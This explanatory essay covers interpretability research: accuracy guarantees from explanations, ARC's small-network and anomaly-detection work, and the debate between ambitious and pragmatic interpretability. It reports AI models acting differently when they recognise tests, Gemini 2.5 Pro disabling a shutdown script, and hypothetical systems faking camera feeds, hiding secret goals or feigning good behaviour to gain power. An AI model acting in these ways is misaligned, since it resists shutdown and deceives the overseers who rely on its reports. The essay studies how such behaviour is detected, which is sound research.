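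Wu and colleagues repeated the coset study's interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not hold, and the results pointed in the same direction. The interventions were therefore weak evidence for the explanation and had not settled the dispute, although opposite results could have counted strongly against the explanation.

The coset explanation also leaves too much open. It requires only that the right pairs cancel, so it fits good and bad networks equally well. For example, if the three places had the numbers 2, 1.9 and −2, matching places would still cancel exactly, but places 1 and 2 would almost cancel too, and the neuron would be nearly useless for telling them apart.

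### Scoring an explanation by what it proves

Wu and his co-authors therefore asked how much of a network's accuracy an explanation can guarantee, and how much computation the guarantee takes. The idea came from earlier work by co-author Jason Gross and others. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs gives its exact accuracy but requires no understanding. Someone who understands how the network works should be able to get a good guarantee with less computation.

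They wrote a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns an accuracy that the network is certain to reach. The guarantee has to be valid even if the explanation is false. The program works in four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates the margin by which the correct answer beats every other answer in the idealised network.
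3. It calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones in a way that reduces this margin.
4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than that limit.

If the correct answer for a pair wins by a margin of 5 points in the idealised network, and the differences between the idealised and real networks can reduce that margin by at most 3, the real network must also get that pair right. If they could reduce it by 6, the program can't count the pair, even though the real network may well be correct. The method saves time because the new explanation implies a symmetry that makes the margin the same for every pair, so one run of the idealised network is enough.

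They applied this to 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running all pairs | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | not given |
| Combined explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The guarantee averaged 50.4% because it was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest. It reached at least 95% for 45 of the 100. Many of the networks where it failed did not fit the explanation. In some, the line along which neurons measured positions varied, and in others, some pairs of points had no neuron. Without these networks, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

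All 100 networks had the properties that both earlier teams had reported, so someone who checked only for those properties would have thought they understood every network. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half, and they discovered the gap when they tried and failed to prove accuracy.

Even a score of zero is only weak evidence against an explanation. The coset explanation describes something real, but to turn it into a guarantee, Wu and his co-authors had to assume the worst about everything it left open. They acknowledge that they may have been too pessimistic, and that no formal rule exists for turning an explanation in words into a proof.

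*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies mathematically why training produces these solutions, for any finite group. *Math for AI safety* (2026) distinguishes the theorem showing that the method based on representations gives correct answers from the evidence that trained networks use it, which comes only from experiments. Researchers still find out which representations a network uses only after training it.

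### Tiny networks that nobody fully understands

Arithmetic in groups is an unusually easy subject for reverse engineering because it has centuries of mathematics behind it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has published *AlgZoo*, a collection of small networks trained on other simple tasks. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next largest that it studied seriously has 432, and ARC does not fully understand it.

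These networks read a sequence of numbers and must output the position of the second-largest. For ARC, explaining such a network means estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its weights. The obvious alternative is to run the network on random inputs and count the errors, which requires no explanation. ARC therefore compares how close the two methods get to the true accuracy with the same amount of computation.

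The smallest example that ARC describes has ten parameters, takes two numbers and outputs the position of the second-largest. ARC's analysis made it possible to build a perfect version by hand. If the hand-built version is given 3 and then 5, its two neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first number. After the second, one neuron computes 5 − 3 = 2 and the other computes 3 − 5 = −2, which becomes 0. The neuron that is still active indicates that the later number was larger, so the second-largest is in the first position. The trained network does almost the same thing, but its weights for the two numbers differ slightly, by about one part in 2,048, so it makes a mistake only when the numbers are nearly equal. ARC used this difference to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate this accurately by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

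ARC has a stricter measure called surprise accounting, which measures in bits the coincidences an explanation leaves unexplained. A yes-or-no fact about the weights adds one bit, and a match with a 1-in-2,048 chance of occurring adds 11 bits, because 2¹¹ = 2,048. For the ten-parameter network, ARC checked 14 facts about the signs and sizes of the weights, made four comparisons, and found two matches of one part in 2,048. The total is 14 + 4 + 22 = 40 bits. ARC also adds any remaining surprise about the network's accuracy, but here it was close to zero. ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits that training used to select the network. It thinks 40 bits is plausibly about right here, though it has no exact figure for the training.

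The 32-parameter network reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to roughly match the efficiency of sampling and to build by hand a version that is right 99.99% of the time.

The network with 432 parameters picks out the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out approximately what five of its 16 neurons do. One computes the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent, and others compute similar maximums with a different number left out. For the sequence 3, 9, 7, leaving out each number in turn gives maximums of 9, 7 and 9, and the one that differs, 7, is the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But the hand-built network needs 22 neurons, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to them. The concept therefore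 passed the test of rebuilding, but ARC still could not explain how the trained network reaches 95.3%.

ARC challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. In the online discussion, one volunteer found that four of the neurons are described well by a short formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that the network makes no mistakes when every number except the two largest is set to zero, and that removing almost any neuron damages the network badly. These findings are useful, but ARC asked for an estimate derived from the weights, and the discussion had not yet produced one.

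ARC has since made progress on an easier problem, estimating the average output of a network with random weights without running it. Its post *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that, for wide networks, is more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the paper behind that post, conjectures that reasoning from the weights can match any other method of estimation, provided one also knows how training chose the weights.

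ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd are offering prizes for better estimates of this kind. AIcrowd calls trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard", and says the existing methods break down in deeper networks. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced that from 18 June the networks would have 32 layers instead of eight. According to one contestant's account, jamesrahenry's *predicting a network without running*, well-designed sampling was still the best approach in that phase.

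Random networks have learned nothing, so success with them would not reveal any concepts. Even a good estimate for a trained network might not give people an idea they could use. ARC wants an automatic method and acknowledges that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for it. If a program estimated accuracy from the weights through millions of steps nobody could follow, it would pass ARC's test but fail Benson-Tilsen's, which requires explaining the idea in a few paragraphs.

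### An order for the tests

An investigator should start with the cheap tests, because an idea that fails on fresh data is not worth weeks of work on a proof. The costs vary from case to case, but this order is reasonable for a neural network:

| Test | Result that counts as failure | False conclusion it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Try the idea on fresh data, including cases where it should not apply | It works only on the examples that suggested it | A description of a few examples is a concept |
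| Repeat the analysis on an untrained network | The idea fits equally well | A success of a flexible method is a discovery about the system |
| Change the part that the idea refers to, and do the same in a system where the idea is known to be false | The output does not change as predicted, or both systems respond alike | The system uses whatever an investigator can read from it |
| Give a written explanation to someone else, or use a model's description of a word in place of the word | Predictions or behaviour are no better than without the explanation | A name or a private hunch is an explanation |
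| Build something that does the task without using the recordings | It does not work, or needs copied values | Predicting a system is the same as understanding it |
| Look for the idea in systems with different details, mixed with systems that lack it | The investigator can't tell them apart | A detail of one system is the general idea |
| Derive a guarantee or an estimate of accuracy from the explanation | It is no better than one could get without the explanation | A true but partial explanation is complete |

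## What can be done while the concepts are still missing

An investigator with no concept to test can sometimes still use the unknown structure. Green, for example, might learn to notice when the program finds an item by an unusual route, without being able to describe the usual one. ARC has tried to turn this idea into a method, which it explains with a puzzle about the Game of Life.

### Two sensors and a glider

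The Game of Life runs on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. Each cell has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.

Under these rules, a five-cell pattern called a glider moves across the grid. Its live cells fit in a 3 × 3 block, with one in the middle of the top row, one at the right of the second row, and three filling the bottom row. At the next step, the top cell dies because it has only one live neighbour, and a cell comes alive below the middle of the bottom row because it has three. After four steps, the original shape reappears one cell to the right and one cell down.

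ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes hypothetical scientists who don't know the game's rules. They have only two sensors, A and B, which lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its cell is alive, which happens on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire 100 steps after A on 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of steps, but this happens on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. The scientists guess that something travels from A to B. They call it a glider, but by that they mean only "whatever makes B fire 100 steps after A".

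They then train a program to generate realistic sensor readings. Suppose it fills a large grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, runs the game for 1,000 steps and reports the two cells. The program reproduces the surplus of A-B patterns, so the reason for the surplus must be somewhere in its workings.

The search for that reason starts by treating all cells as independent. A cell is alive after one step if it had exactly three live neighbours, or if it was alive and had exactly two:

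56 × 0.1³ × 0.9⁵ + 0.1 × 28 × 0.1² × 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.033 + 0.015 ≈ 5%.

There are 56 ways to choose three neighbours out of eight, and 28 ways to choose two. Repeating the calculation for later steps gives a rough estimate of how often each sensor fires, but no connection between the sensors, so the surplus is still unexplained.

A better argument follows one chain of events. The starting grid contains the five cells of a glider, nothing gets in its way, and the rules carry it through A and, 25 × 4 = 100 steps later, through B. ARC puts the chance of a glider at about 0.004% per cell, which matches 0.1⁵ = 0.001% for five live cells multiplied by the four shapes a glider takes as it moves. So the argument predicts A-B patterns on about 0.004% of steps. This estimate is crude, but it is 40 times the rate expected if the sensors were independent and nearly half the observed rate.

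The argument also gives a test for new cases. Whenever B fires 100 steps after A, a computer can check whether the five cells appeared in the program's grid and whether their path was clear. If both are true, a glider caused the pattern. In this example a person could learn what a glider is from the argument, but the test works even if nobody understands the concept.

### When several causes look alike

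The method needs a model that reproduces the correlation and whose workings can be inspected. It also needs an automatic way to find arguments like the one about gliders, and a rule for deciding whether an argument applies to a single case. Finally, the correlation in the scientists' initial data must nearly always have the cause they are interested in.

ARC illustrates the last requirement with three ways in which an A-B pattern could arise:

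| Cause | Share of steps |
|---|---|
| A glider travels from A to B | 0.004% |
| Both sensors fire by coincidence | 0.0001% |
| An "acorn", a small pattern that expands, appears between the sensors and sets off both | 0.000001% |

An explanation that lists all three would fit every case, so it couldn't be used to pick out gliders. An explanation of the surplus can easily leave out coincidences, because they produce some A-B patterns but none of the surplus.

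To exclude acorns, ARC would require an explanation to account for, say, 99.9% of the correlation in the original data. The scientists would flag a new case if at least one explanation that meets this threshold fails to cover it. If gliders produce 99.99% of the correlation, an explanation without acorns meets the threshold, so the scientists would flag every acorn.

This works only because acorns are rare. If they produced 30% of the correlation, any explanation would have to include them, and the scientists would have a detector for two different things without knowing it. They would need another observation to separate the two, such as whether the patterns are more common when few cells near the sensors are alive.

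The threshold also causes false alarms. A glider gun is an arrangement of cells that keeps producing gliders. The original argument includes the claim that gliders form by chance in the starting grid, so it doesn't cover a glider from a gun, and the scientists would flag a real glider. ARC proposes looking for the latest common cause of both sensors firing, which is the glider rather than whatever produced it. (A natural latent is also something that two parts share.) ARC isn't sure this will work.

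Another problem is that every new case is unusual in some way. For example, cell 33,004 might be alive and cell 40,092 dead, a combination that was rare in the original data. Someone could split the glider argument into one part for grids with this combination and another for grids without it, then drop the first part. The remaining argument still meets the threshold but doesn't cover the new case. Since this works for any case, the scientists would have to flag every new case. ARC hopes to find a definition of "explanation" that rules out such splitting.

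### Explanations that nobody has to understand

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes the same approach for neural networks. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to reveal what it has worked out.) The standard example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. In the training data, the cameras always show the diamond because it is there, so a formal explanation of the camera images will depend on the diamond's presence. If the system later steals the diamond and feeds the cameras a false picture, the images will look the same, but the old explanation will no longer account for them. An automatic check could flag this even though no human knows how the network represents diamonds, vaults or theft.

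ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes explanations of a network that are written in a formal language for an algorithm to read. Such an explanation may be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. ARC contrasts this with most interpretability research, which aims for partial human understanding.

Such an explanation could reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the probability of a rare disaster. Suppose the disaster happens exactly when three conditions all hold, each condition has a probability of one in a million, and the explanation shows that they are independent. The probability of disaster is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating it by running the network on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, whereas estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million in total.

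ARC also wants its estimates never to assume that a network's unobserved behaviour resembles its observed behaviour. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred test inputs and nothing in its structure explains why, the estimate may count those hundred inputs but must not treat them as typical of the rest. The rule is meant for networks that behave well only during testing.

### How far this work has got

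ARC's method for estimating the average output of wide networks with random weights can also estimate the probability of some rare events. It sometimes estimated, with an error below 30%, probabilities 100 times smaller than test runs could detect with about the same amount of computation. But the method relies on the weights being random. For trained networks, ARC expects to need additional "advice" about their structure, updated at every step of training, and doesn't yet know how to produce it.

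Anomaly detection is further from being usable. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, described the obstacles in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025). Suppose a robber attacks the vault with a swarm of tiny robots, and the AI system defends the diamond with a swarm of its own. The diamond stays in the vault, but not for any reason found in the training data. Matolcsi doubts that any rule can classify this case as harmless and still flag camera tampering. He expects false alarms even when a robber brings a new type of drill, though his former colleagues expect them only in stranger situations.

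He also worries about the opposite error. A system might behave well in training only because good behaviour helps it gain power, and later betray its users for the same purpose. In one sense it would still be acting for its usual reason, so an explanation based on that reason would also cover the betrayal.

ARC responds to the problem of false alarms by arguing that tampering is fragile. Suppose the system has tampered with two cameras. If researchers remove half of its actions, one camera may show the diamond while the other shows an empty vault. If the system was guarding the diamond honestly, removing half of its actions might lose the diamond, but the cameras would still agree. Matolcsi finds the idea clever but notes an exception. If a robber is tampering with the cameras and the system is protecting them, removing half of its actions leaves some cameras unprotected, and an honest system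 looks as if it had tampered with them. No particular objection worries him as much as the fact that nobody has a working algorithm or knows what one would look like.

ARC itself has become more cautious. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a post by one of its researchers, lists anomaly detection as optional and "mostly on the back burner", because nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The post also gives a reason inspecting a finished network might never be enough. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If a network's weights could be scrambled like this, an investigator would have to record the network's structure as training creates it, as ARC now plans to do.

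In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, says it is very likely that every surprising result of a computation has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, and about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals in time. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

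### Whether complete explanations should remain the aim

ARC still wants a complete explanation, even if people can't understand it, but Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it no longer aims to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now picks problems that matter for safety, represents each by a task that researchers can try on today's models, and judges methods by how well they do on that task. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning.

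The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. On existing tests the model misbehaved 0% of the time, but it had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Nobody had to explain the network to discover that the original result was misleading. (The direction might itself have contained something that caused misbehaviour, which Nanda's team considers unlikely but worth checking.)

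Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. Researchers read its reasoning and found that it was confused about whether to prioritize finishing its task or allowing the shutdown. When they stated clearly that shutdown came first, it always complied, so an elaborate study of its activations was unnecessary.

The team also draws on its own disappointing experience with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 improving how accurately they reconstruct activations, but learned little about whether they were useful. It learned more by trying them on practical tasks. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built from a few autoencoder units would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

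Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few of its values. Each printout gives a little information, but the programmer can stay misled for a long time. A debugger shows the program's whole state and often reveals several false assumptions at once, including ones the programmer didn't know they were making. Gao also argues that future systems will differ from present ones, and that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

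He disagrees that ambitious work lacks a measure of progress. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised, which leaves plenty of room to improve, and methods have improved on weaker tests. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model using more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in all. Gao and his colleagues have since explained behaviours of similar complexity using about six channels and neurons. But they trained those models to have few connections, and they still only hope to apply the approach to existing models.

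One commenter replied to Gao that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in their head. Answering even one question with certainty would mean ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that might change the answer. Someone who settles for a fairly reliable answer is doing much the same as the pragmatists. Nanda has come to a similar view, and told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead.

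Another commenter answered for the ambitious side that useful signals become less reliable with use. If developers keep adjusting a model until a detector stops flagging it, they may end up with a model that misbehaves in a way the detector misses. A deeper understanding might let them correct the cause, and might be harder to evade. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) adds that when researchers judge each project by whether it beats simpler methods on a task, they keep the projects that score well, whether or not those projects produced any understanding. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* asks what could replace the guarantees that complete explanations might one day provide, such as certainty that a system is reporting its beliefs honestly.

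Nanda's team accepts that in a strict sense it has given up, but says that making AI safe doesn't require near-complete explanations. The team agrees that undirected curiosity may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and wants some researchers to keep working that way. But it thinks too many already prefer such work, and many persist too long with ideas that lead nowhere. It usually advises researchers to explore for about two weeks, then look for a task on which the new idea makes a difference.

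Two weeks may be too short for someone in Green's position. An early check could eliminate the idea that an item's place depends on the item, because that idea predicts nothing by itself. The team's rules do let researchers choose the task after having the idea and extend the deadline once, but researchers still have to describe the task in concepts they already have. The pragmatic approach is therefore better at showing that a familiar explanation has failed, as it did with Sonnet 4.5, than at supplying the missing one. The ambitious approach might supply it, but so far it has produced complete explanations only for very small networks or narrow behaviours.

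### When nothing turns up

While the concept is missing, the most tempting unsafe conclusion under either approach is that something is absent because no test detected it. Green could search the memory for sorted lists and alphabetical indexes, correctly report that there are none, and wrongly conclude that the program has no fast way to find an item.

The size of the error depends on how much the tests overlook. Suppose auditors think there is a 20% chance that a model is deceiving its users. Their tests never raise a false alarm, and they catch 90% of deceptions that work in ways the auditors know about. If all deceptions worked in those ways, a clean result would reduce the 20% to

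0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%.

If half of them work in some unknown way that the tests always miss, the tests catch only 45% overall, and the same clean result leaves a chance of

0.2 × 0.55 / (0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8) ≈ 12%.

The auditors can't tell which figure is right, because they don't know how many kinds of deception they have failed to imagine.

Running more tests of the same type doesn't help with this. If graders find no failures in 3,000 randomly chosen conversations, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, but only for failures they would recognise, in conversations like the ones they sampled. With Sonnet 4.5, running more tests that the model could recognise as tests could have made the estimate of 0% more precise.

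An autoencoder may have no unit for a concept that is present in the activations, and a larger autoencoder may find it, so a missing unit is weak evidence that the concept is absent. If an anomaly detector flagged nothing, that would mean only that the existing explanation of the model's behavior on its training data also covers the new case. If that data already contained small acts of sabotage that nobody noticed, the explanation might cover those too.

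Researchers can measure part of what their tests miss by hiding something and having others look for it. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a secret goal, and colleagues who had not been told the goal tried to discover it. Nanda's team regards this as a good test of understanding, but warns that the searchers had a collection of texts that included some of the suspicious training documents, so a clever text search could have been enough. Repeating the exercise with many goals would show how often a method misses the kinds of goal that researchers think of planting, but not how often it misses goals that depend on a concept nobody has.
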